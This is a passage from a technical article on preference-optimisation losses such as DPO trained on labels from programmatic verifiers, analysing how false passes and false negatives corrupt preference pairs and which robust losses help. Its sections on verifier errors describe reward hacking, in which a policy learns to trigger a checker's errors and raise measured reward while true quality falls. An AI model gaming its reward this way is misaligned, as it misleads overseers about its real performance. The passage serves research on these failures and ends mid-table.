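# Ranking losses trained on labels from a programmatic verifier: how they work and how they fail

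## From a checker's verdict to a ranking loss

A ranking loss is a formula that penalises a model for placing a worse item above a better one. Developers of large language models use such losses after the initial training on text, to make good responses more probable and bad ones less so. The best-known example is DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) designed for comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Many developers have since replaced the person with a verifier, a program that scores responses automatically, for example by comparing a final answer with an answer key, running a database query or executing unit tests (short checks that a piece of code gives the right output). The resulting label still marks one response as chosen and one as rejected, and the loss treats it in the same way as a human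 label, but it carries different information and goes wrong in different ways.

### One prompt through the pipeline

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's open model Llama-2-70B-Chat on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The correct answer, her total for the two months, is 72.

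The policy (the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses) writes 30 solutions, each a chain of reasoning that ends in a number. The verifier gives a reward of 1 if the number equals 72 and 0 otherwise. Suppose 12 solutions pass and 18 fail. Pairing each passing solution with each failing one gives 216 possible preference pairs. Pang and colleagues used ten pairs per problem, going through the two lists in parallel to include as many different solutions as possible. They trained on the pairs, sampled new solutions from the updated policy, and ran this cycle four times.

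If a problem's solutions all pass or all fail, they yield no pair, and the general recipe drops the problem. Verification therefore also favours problems that the current policy sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues kept the hardest problems by adding the human-written solution to the passing list. In the last two rounds, they also raised the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of generation, from 0.8 to 1.3, hoping to still get enough wrong answers.

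Other pipelines construct pairs differently. *Q-Reflector* (2026) uses a model that compares screenshots from before and after an action in a graphical interface and gives a verdict on the action. Its developers sampled five responses per input and paired those whose verdict matched an audited label with those whose verdict did not, which produced 559 pairs from 880 inputs. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) uses a verifier with graded scores and pairs the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one.

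The pairing rule matters because DPO receives only the finished pairs, not the scores behind them. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) kept the base model, the scoring model, the training pool and the number of pairs (4,000) fixed and changed only the rule that ranked the candidates. DPO on pairs from a hard gate reached 0.758 on an answer measure over sixteen samples, compared with 0.596 on pairs from an evenly weighted sum. A rule that selects answers well can still build poor pairs. DPO reached only 0.571 on pairs from the weighting that did best at picking a single answer on validation data.

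### What changes without a human judge

A checker makes it easy to label many solutions. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so sampling 30 solutions to each gives about 225,000 verdicts per round. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), checkable rewards remove both the cost of collecting human preferences and their subjectivity. A deterministic program also gives the same verdict every time it checks the same solution, while human judgments vary. When Rafailov and colleagues asked volunteers to compare summaries, the raters agreed with each other 65% of the time in one comparison of systems and 87% in another.

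A binary verifier's labels lack much of the detail in a human judgement. Thirty solutions form 435 pairs. If 12 solutions pass and 18 fail, the verifier orders only the 216 pairs that contain one pass and one failure. It gives no information about how to order the other 219, although a teacher might well prefer a clear correct solution to a muddled one.

The program also cannot detect errors in anything it does not test. An exact match on the final number passes a solution that reaches 72 through two mistakes that cancel out. The *Q-Reflector* pairs have the same limit, since a correct verdict on a screenshot does not guarantee a correct explanation. The subjectivity seems to have moved to the choice of what to test, which somebody still has to make.

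### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

DPO builds on a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

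Here $y_w$ is the winning (chosen) response, $y_l$ is the losing (rejected) one, $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a reward lead of 2 gives about 0.88. The model has no outcome for a tie (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*), so every training pair needs a winner.

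Before DPO, developers fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons and then used reinforcement learning to raise its score. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. They started from the usual goal, which is to maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A larger $\beta$ makes movement more expensive. The policy that best meets this goal has a known form:

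$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The part that remains, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the implicit reward of a response. For the policy in training, call it $\hat r_\theta(y)$. The margin $m$ of a pair is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the DPO loss is the negative log of the Bradley-Terry probability at that margin:

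$$m = \hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big]$$

The subscript $\theta$ stands for the policy's trainable parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all pairs in the dataset. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Pang and colleagues chose for GSM8K, a margin of 2 means that the chosen response's log-probability relative to the reference model is 20 higher than the rejected response's.

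Training follows the gradient of this loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The difference in the inner brackets is the direction that makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights each pair, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. When training starts from the reference model, every margin is 0 and every pair has weight 0.5. The weight is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

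"Ranks wrongly" here refers to implicit rewards, which measure change from the reference model. A chosen response can be far more probable than the rejected one and still have a negative margin, if its probability relative to the rejected one has fallen during training. The formula also does not account for wrong labels, so a policy that correctly favours the response marked "rejected" gets an especially strong push in the wrong direction.

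The Bradley-Terry model suits labels from human raters better than labels from programs. If 70 of 100 raters prefer one summary to another, the loss over those 100 labels is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85, and rises at larger margins. A deterministic verifier would return the same label every time, so no finite margin would minimise the loss.

### Target margins, lists and groups

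Several later losses set a target for the margin. Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses DPO's tendency to overfit when preferences are deterministic, as they usually are with a verifier. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives a form of IPO that replaces $-\log\sigma(m)$ with $(m-1)^2$, which penalizes a margin above the target as much as one equally far below it. SimPO drops the reference model, divides each log-probability by the length of the response, and subtracts a target lead before applying the logistic function. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SLiC-HF, whose ranking term falls to zero once the chosen response's log-probability leads by a set amount. Another option is to multiply each pair's loss by a weight, such as the gap between the two responses' scores. With a binary verifier that gap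 is 1 for every pair, so weighting by it requires graded scores, such as the share of unit tests a program passes.

Listwise losses work on more than two responses at once. Most use the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best of all $K$ responses, then the best of those left, and so on. Each choice has a probability proportional to the exponential of the reward:

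$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

For two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Replacing $r$ with the implicit reward gives a listwise version of DPO. A developer can also split a ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and train on those. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, note that this keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking.

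However, verifiers seldom supply a full ranking. A single binary check ranks every correct response above every incorrect one but doesn't order the responses within either group. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) study the use of several checks in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. Suppose program A passes tests 1 and 2, program B passes only test 3, and program C passes only test 1. A score that requires every test to pass rates all three equally. A score that counts passed tests puts A above both B and C. Yamashita and colleagues accept only the comparison of A over C, because A passes every test that C passes and one more. Their loss adds up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of all complete rankings that respect the accepted comparisons. With a single comparison, as here, it reduces to DPO.

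They tested this on a small policy that fills in the blanks of a FizzBuzz program, a beginner's exercise about divisibility, and checked each program on 60 inputs. After roughly 96,000 to 100,000 sampled programs, the policy had a 90% chance of producing a fully correct one. When the same likelihood was restricted to comparisons between fully correct programs and all others, the policy did not reach 90% within 512,000 samples. The restricted version provided no training signal until the policy happened to sample a fully correct program.

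Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same question, instead of forming pairs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method and sampled 64 responses to each question from the current policy. GRPO scales each response's difference from the average by the spread of rewards in the group. Training then makes responses above the average more probable and those below it less probable, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the model becoming more like the answers marked correct and less like the others. If all the responses to a prompt get the same reward, the comparison gives no signal, just as DPO gets no pair from that prompt.

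*DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a trained reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a verifier replaces the reward model, and it used an older algorithm, PPO. Pairing GRPO with a verifier became common later, and much of the recent evidence on verifier errors comes from that combination. How far each finding applies to DPO is an open question. *DeepSeekMath* puts GRPO and DPO in one framework, in which both multiply the gradient of a response's log-probability by a coefficient, but they compute the coefficient differently and train on different responses. Standard DPO is offline and uses responses generated once beforehand, while GRPO is online and samples new ones from the current policy.

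### Verifier errors and reward hacking

A false positive, or false pass, is a wrong response that the verifier accepts. A false negative is a correct response that it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines the false-positive rate as the share of wrong responses that pass and the false-negative rate as the share of correct responses that fail. Both rates depend on what the designer counts as correct. For example, a solution with two mistakes that cancel out is a legitimate pass if only the final answer matters, but a false positive if the reasoning should be valid too.

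Simple programs make both errors. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were rewritten but mathematically identical to the reference. The same audit found a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger.

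How the verifier's errors are distributed also matters. The probability of a random error can depend on whether the response is correct, but not on anything else about the prompt or response. A systematic error correlates with some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword, and a policy can learn to produce that property.

This can lead to reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward while the intended quality falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but whose reward counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic earns a measured reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0 and is worth 2. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite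 orders, as the robot's reward and the owner's values do here. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a stricter test, under which hacking occurs only when the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. A run that first gains ten points of real accuracy and then loses five while its measured reward keeps climbing would not count as hacking under this test, even though it should have been stopped earlier.

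### Three kinds of failure

Training on a verifier's labels can fail because the labels are wrong, because the loss harms the policy even when the labels are right, or because the policy learns to pass the check without doing the task. More than one of these problems can occur in the same run, but they need different fixes.

Labels can be wrong even when the policy does nothing to cause the error. If the verifier misclassifies a response, the loss trains the policy on a pair whose ranking is reversed or meaningless. Using a better verifier or rechecking the labels removes the problem.

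Neither would help with damage from the loss itself. The DPO loss depends only on the margin, which can widen while both responses become less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 5 and that of the rejected one by 25, the margin rises by 2 and the loss goes down. Pang and colleagues observed this pattern on GSM8K with exact-match labels, where the chosen solutions became less probable under plain DPO even as the margin kept growing. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the probability of the chosen solution prevented the fall.

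Exploitation requires both a flaw in the verifier and a policy that finds it. In the RLVR experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the harm from false positives tied to a behaviour depended mainly on how often the policy showed that behaviour at the start and on how well the behaviour went together with correct answers. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), the tests for programming tasks passed the same kinds of wrong code every time, but the policy did not learn to seek out these false passes, and the amount of reward going to them stayed flat over RLVR training.

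Offline training limits exploitation of the verifier because the policy cannot earn reward for a trick that is absent from the stored responses. The policy can still learn from stored responses that the verifier wrongly passed, and each new round of sampling gives it another chance to find more of these errors.

Telling the three apart requires a second, more trusted check on the same responses. If it contradicts many of the original labels, the labels are at fault. If it confirms them and accuracy still drops, the loss is more likely the cause. If the model is exploiting the verifier, the verifier's reward rises during training while the trusted score stays flat or falls.

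## What a wrong verdict does to a preference pair

Most wrong labels from a verifier create a hidden tie, a pair labeled as a strict preference although its two responses are both correct or both wrong. If the verifier fails a correct solution, that solution becomes the rejected response, often paired with another correct one. If it passes a wrong solution, that solution becomes the chosen response, and the rejected one is often wrong too. A preference is reversed only when the verifier makes both errors in the same pair, passing the wrong response and failing the correct one. Research on noisy preferences has mostly dealt with reversals, so its remedies may not suit verifier labels well.

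### Four kinds of pair

Take a single prompt on which a share $p$ of the policy's responses are truly correct. The verifier accepts a correct response with probability $t$ (the true-positive rate) and a wrong one with probability $f$ (the false-positive rate). The pipeline draws the chosen response at random from those accepted and the rejected response from those refused. By Bayes' rule, the chosen response is correct with probability $a$ and the rejected one with probability $b$:

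$$a = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}, \qquad b = \frac{p(1-t)}{p(1-t) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The two draws are independent, so the chances of the four possible pairs are:

- right order (chosen correct, rejected wrong): $a(1-b)$
- both correct: $ab$
- both wrong: $(1-a)(1-b)$
- inverted (chosen wrong, rejected correct): $(1-a)b$

Gupta and Joshi report verifier error rates from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), measured on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, so $t=0.896$ and $f=0$. An LLM verifier, a language model that judges the response, had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives, so $t=0.838$ and $f=0.336$. The pass rates in the table are illustrative.

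| Verifier | Pass rate $p$ | Right order | Both correct | Both wrong | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 0.1 | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Rule checker | 0.5 | 90.6% | 9.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Rule checker | 0.9 | 51.7% | 48.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLM verifier | 0.1 | 21.1% | 0.6% | 76.2% | 2.1% |
| LLM verifier | 0.5 | 57.4% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 5.6% |
| LLM verifier | 0.9 | 30.0% | 65.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% |

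When 90% of responses are correct ($p=0.9$), the rule checker labels about 91% of all responses correctly, yet nearly half of its pairs are hidden ties, in which both responses are correct. Out of 100 responses, it rejects all 10 wrong ones and about 9 of the 90 correct ones, so almost half of the rejected responses are correct. The LLM verifier has the opposite problem on a hard prompt, where most of its "chosen" responses are wrong. At $p=0.1$, it accepts about 8 of the 10 correct responses and about 30 of the 90 wrong ones.

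Hidden ties outnumber inverted pairs in every row that has any errors. This holds whenever $t$ is greater than $f$, because $a$ is then greater than $b$. If $a$ is at least one half, pairs with two correct responses are at least as common as inverted ones. If $a$ is below one half, so is $b$, and pairs with two wrong responses are more common than inverted ones.

A wrong answer key breaks the condition, because the checker then rejects every correct response to that prompt and accepts only those that match the wrong key. At $p=0.9$, at least 90% of the resulting pairs would be inverted. Inversions from a rule checker are therefore likely to cluster on a few prompts, unlike the uniform random flips that most experiments use.

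### Error rates beyond MATH-500

Rule-based checkers in general seem to err mainly by rejecting correct responses. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, these checkers have a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics, so almost everything they accept is correct. Their average recall, which equals $t$, is between 0.86 and 0.93 on mathematics but only between 0.35 and 0.58 on general-science questions. With no false positives and a pass rate of one half, the general-science range would make 30% to 39% of pairs hidden ties between two correct responses.

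An audit of 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected found that 38.5% were correct. The checker had usually rejected these because of differences in language, formatting or notation. It rejects the same notation every time, so when both responses in a pair are correct, the label favours the one written in the form the checker accepts. Training on these pairs moves the policy towards that form. This may be harmless, or even useful if the notation matters, but it teaches no mathematics and makes some correct solutions less probable.

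Model-based verifiers lean towards accepting, with exceptions. The survey includes AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model for mathematics that wrongly accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but refused 39.2% of correct ones. (Unit tests, which the survey treats separately, mostly fail by accepting wrong programs.)

Error rates also vary with the problem and the policy. One verifier that worked without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. As the policy got stronger, the share of wrong responses that the verifier caught fell from 68% to 17%. Values of $t$ and $f$ measured once on a fixed set of answers are therefore a rough guide to the pairs used in a later round of training. The rates can also rise because the policy learns to trigger the errors.

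### Prompts that should yield no pairs

A pipeline that drops prompts with unanimous verdicts is meant to skip problems that the policy never solves. False passes defeat this filter. Suppose that all 64 responses to a prompt are wrong and that the verifier accepts 2% of wrong responses, independently of one another. The chance of at least one false pass is

$$1 - (1-0.02)^{64} \approx 0.73$$

Both responses in every pair from such a prompt are wrong. The pipeline can turn a single false pass into many pairs by matching it with each of the 63 rejected responses. If the pipeline takes a fixed number of pairs per prompt, the unsolved problem may get as much weight in training as a correctly solved one.

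False negatives cause the same problem on prompts that the policy always solves. The rule checker has a false-negative rate of 10.4%, so it has a 96% chance of rejecting at least one of 30 correct responses to such a prompt. Every preference pair from that prompt then ranks one correct solution above another.

Assuming that the checker's errors are independent overstates both figures. If 40 of the 64 responses end in the same wrong number, a deterministic answer checker gives all 40 the same verdict. Gupta and Joshi cite an intraclass correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight responses, so failures tend strongly to occur together, although shared prompt difficulty may explain part of the correlation. If errors are correlated, fewer unsolved prompts would get through the filter, but those that did would have more false passes.

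### The pull of a mislabelled pair

Suppose the policy has learned to rank a correct response above a wrong one by a margin of 3. If the label is correct, $m=3$ and DPO's weight $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.05. If the label is inverted, $m=-3$ and the weight is 0.95. The inverted pair gets about 20 times the weight of the correctly labelled one, and its weight approaches 1 as the policy improves.

Inverted pairs limit how far the policy can separate correct responses from wrong ones. In the LLM verifier example at $p=0.1$, there are about 10.2 correctly ordered pairs for each inverted one. If all pairs had the same true-order margin, the opposing pulls would balance when that margin reached $\log 10.2$, or about 2.3.

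A hidden tie, a pair of equally good responses that the verifier labels differently, starts with a gradient weight of 0.5, like any other pair. If the labels on similar ties are random, the average loss is lowest at a margin of zero. If they consistently favor the same kind of response, as when a checker rejects correct answers written in a certain notation, the margin keeps growing. The loss then falls steadily, and the training statistics look as they would for a correctly labeled pair.

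Chen and colleagues measured the effect of ties on plain DPO in machine translation. They sampled 32 translations per sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a translation with a reference. For each sentence, they made a clear pair from the best and worst translations and a tied pair from the two different translations with the closest scores, labeling the slightly higher one the winner. On Chinese-to-English this gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. Adding the tied pairs lowered translation quality at nearly every distance from the reference model, and it also kept the policy closer to that model. BLEURT is automatic, like a verifier, but it gives graded scores, and its near-ties are milder than a pair in which a wrong answer that falsely passed beats an equally wrong one.

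### Correcting for a known flip rate

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is reversed. It mixes the loss for the given label with the loss for the opposite label. Writing $\ell(m)$ for $-\log\sigma(m)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

This gives each pair the weight $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$. Once the margin passes $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, about 2.2 for $\varepsilon=0.1$, the weight turns negative and gradient descent shrinks the margin.

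Robust DPO (rDPO), by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, subtracts the opposite loss instead. Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, set out its assumption, which is that each label flips at random with a probability below one half. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

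The corrected loss weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. This is larger than DPO's weight on every pair, including the inverted ones, so the correction works only on average. With a true-order margin of 3 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, nine out of ten pairs are labelled correctly and have weight 0.172, while the inverted pair has weight 1.078. The average pull is 0.047 in the right direction, exactly what clean labels would give.

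Distributionally robustifying DPO (Dr. DPO) does not need a flip rate. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, replace the average over pairs with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\Big]$$

This multiplies each pair's usual weight by $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$, divided by the average of that quantity over the data. Pairs whose labels contradict the policy lose influence, and a smaller $\beta'$ strengthens this reduction. A correct pair and an inverted pair with the same true-order margin have equal weight at $\beta'=1$, but at $\beta'=0.5$ the inverted pair has a twentieth of the correct pair's weight.

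The table compares the weights, with a flip probability of 0.1 for cDPO, rDPO and FA-DPO (a loss with a separate flip probability for each pair). The Dr. DPO weight uses $\beta'=1$ and leaves out the division by the average.

| Loss | Correct label, $m=3$ | Inverted label, $m=-3$ | New hidden tie, $m=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| cDPO | −0.05 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| rDPO | 0.17 | 1.08 | 0.63 |
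| Dr. DPO | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| FA-DPO | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

None of these losses removes the effect of a hidden tie. rDPO makes that effect stronger, and Dr. DPO gives the most weight to pairs with a margin near zero. Setting $\varepsilon$ to the true flip rate would barely help in the LLM verifier example at $p=0.1$. That rate is about 0.02, so cDPO would lower the weight of a new tie only from 0.50 to 0.48, even though both responses would be wrong in three quarters of the pairs.

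The experiments behind these methods reverse labels that seldom come from a program that checks answers. In sentiment tests on film reviews, where a trained classifier supplied the rewards, Wu and colleagues swapped the two responses in a share of the pairs. Swapping 10% or 30% slowed DPO's learning over one epoch, and at 40% lowering $\beta$ did not restore performance. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared Dr. DPO and other robust losses on UltraFeedback, whose preference labels are based on a language model's scores. On one set of test prompts, Dr. DPO's win rate against DPO trained on clean labels fell from 51% with 5% of labels swapped to 34% with 30% swapped, although a different $\beta'$ might have done better.

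### Estimating which labels are wrong

A verifier's errors depend on what it is checking, so one flip rate for all pairs is a poor description. Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), from Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, gives each pair its own flip probability $\varepsilon_x$. A small logistic model estimates it from the lengths of the responses, their probability under the policy, and their implicit rewards. The loss is the negative log of

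$$(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-m)$$

A pair whose label has a flip probability of $\varepsilon_x=0.5$ contributes no gradient, and above 0.5 the gradient reverses direction. Training alternates between updating the flip model and updating the policy.

Xu and colleagues tested the loss on Pythia-1B, a small language model, with UltraFeedback labels that they flipped according to features of the pair. They measured accuracy as the share of clean test pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly.

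| Loss | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 51.9% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 53.9% |
| rDPO | 70.1% | 47.7% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 70.8% |

FA-DPO's lead is large, but the test favors it. The simulated flips came from a logistic model, the same form that FA-DPO fits, and they closely followed response length. Xu and colleagues restricted the fitted model to length features for these runs, so it did not match the simulation perfectly, but length still provided most of the signal. When a checker rejects "0.5" but accepts "1/2", its errors do not follow response length. FA-DPO might work on verifier labels if it used features such as answer format, but the experiments did not test this.

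*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO; Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) avoids choosing features. It gives each label a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the label as given, 0 reverses it, and one half removes the pair's influence. A penalty keeps $w$ at exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts the label clearly enough. Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy.

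They also prove a limit on what any such method can detect. Even if the true margin $d$ is known and each label has a 50% chance of being flipped, the lowest possible error rate in deciding whether one label is flipped is $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. This is about 5% at a margin of 3, 27% at a margin of 1 and 50% at zero. Having several human annotators label the same pair could overcome this limit. Rerunning a deterministic verifier would not help, so a second label has to come from a different check.

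Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, with a share of the labels flipped at random. The table below shows win rates, judged by a reward model, against DPO trained for the same time on the unflipped labels. It includes PLC-DPO, Cho and colleagues' method.

| Loss | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
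| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Here rDPO beats cDPO, whereas Xu and colleagues found the reverse at a 40% flip rate. The two studies measure different things, but the type of flip probably matters too. Luo and colleagues flipped labels at random, as rDPO assumes, and gave rDPO the true flip rate. Xu and colleagues' flips depended on the content, and verifier errors are more like those.

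RW-DPO missed most of the flipped pairs. It reduced the weight of 30% to 31% of them, and of 11% to 13% of the clean pairs. In a simulation with a simple linear model, where only clear-cut comparisons were flipped, it reduced the weight of 95% of flipped pairs and 0.8% of clean ones. This suggests that a language model's margins are a much weaker guide to wrong labels than the theory assumes. Luo and colleagues leave ties for future work.

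### Losses with a place for ties

PLC-DPO (posterior label correction) is the one remedy here that looks for hidden ties. It treats every label as possibly clean, flipped or tied. First it standardises the pair's margin, subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. A high value counts as evidence for a clean label, a low one for a flip, and one near zero for a tie. These scores become three weights $q$ that add up to one, and the loss mixes three terms:

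$$q_{\text{clean}}\,\ell(m) + q_{\text{flip}}\,\ell(-m) + q_{\text{tie}}\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)$$

The last term is smallest at zero margin, so it pulls the implicit rewards of the two responses back towards each other. Training starts with plain DPO and adds the correction later. The correction has more effect on pairs where one of the three weights is clearly larger than the other two.

Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose original scores were exactly equal. As the share of ties rose from zero to 30%, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. At 30% ties, PLC-DPO's win rate was 68.5%, against 51.6% for RE-PO, which reweights the two directions of a label but has no tie option. This is the most relevant result for verifier labels, although the scores came from a language model and the ties were artificial. The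 tie option mattered less on the ordinary data, where removing it lowered the average win rate over four test sets from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flip option lowered it to 51.6%.

It is less clear that PLC-DPO works by finding the bad labels. With only 5% of labels swapped, it put 26.5% of its total weight on "flipped". When Luo and colleagues traced its corrections, the share that fell on flipped pairs equaled the flip rate at 10%, 20% and 30%, as it would if the corrections were random. PLC-DPO also beat DPO when no flips were added. Part of its benefit may therefore come from restraining margins in general, which could help with ties too, though not for the reason its design suggests.

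The standardisation also mishandles ties in verifier data. It subtracts the mean, so the tie option favours pairs with an average margin rather than a margin of zero. If the mean and standard deviation are both 2, a true tie with a margin of zero gets a standardised value of −1, which is evidence for a flip. A tie that the checker always labels the same way can also build up a large margin during the plain DPO phase and then look clean.

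If the ties are known in advance, a loss can model them directly. Chen and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry model with older models that have three outcomes. In the version based on Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, a response wins only if it clears a threshold $\alpha$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma(m-\alpha), \qquad P(y_l \succ y_w) = \sigma(-m-\alpha)$$

The remaining probability goes to a tie. With $\alpha=\log 3$, the value used in the paper, two equal responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. At a margin of 3, the probabilities are 87% for a win, 11% for a tie and 2% for a loss. Pairs marked as ties push the margin towards zero, and pairs with a winner push it up. On the translation and summarisation data, this loss and a similar one based on Davidson's model avoided the drop in quality that tied pairs caused in plain DPO.

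A binary verifier can supply such ties without extra labels, because any two responses with the same verdict form one. This doesn't fix hidden ties, which are still marked as wins. The visible ties can also be wrong. For the LLM verifier at $p=0.1$, a pair of accepted responses has a 34% chance of containing one correct and one wrong answer, and the loss would then push the two together.

### When DPO adds nothing to finetuning

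The losses above assume a reasonably good starting model. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied the case where the earlier training data is unreliable too. They first finetuned a larger model on demonstrations written by a smaller one, then ran DPO on comparisons from a classifier built on the same small model. The tasks were GSM8K, a database-query benchmark and instruction following with safety prompts. They scored the first two by exact match and query execution, but the training labels came from the classifier, so the label errors were those of a weak judge rather than a program.

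DPO gave little or no improvement over the finetuned model, and sometimes made it worse. On GSM8K, with a 2-billion-parameter model supervising a 7-billion-parameter one, accuracy fell from 35.9% after the first round of DPO to 34.1% after the fourth. Filtering the labels had already helped, since one round gave 32% accuracy with all the comparisons and 36% with only the 15% on which the classifier was most confident. DPO did improve the same starting model when Ye and colleagues used an oracle that checked answers against the ground truth.

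They trace the failure to $\beta$, the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With oracle labels, a small $\beta$ worked best because it allowed large changes. With unreliable labels, a small $\beta$ made the policy fit the errors, and only a fairly large one gave any gain. But a large $\beta$ also stopped the policy from unlearning the mistakes in the demonstrations. Wu and colleagues had found that a worse starting model needs a smaller $\beta$. If the starting model and the comparisons are both poor, the two requirements conflict and there may be no good value.

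The robust losses did not solve this problem. The table gives GSM8K accuracy, and its last row shows Ye and colleagues' alternative, iterative label refinement (ILR).

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
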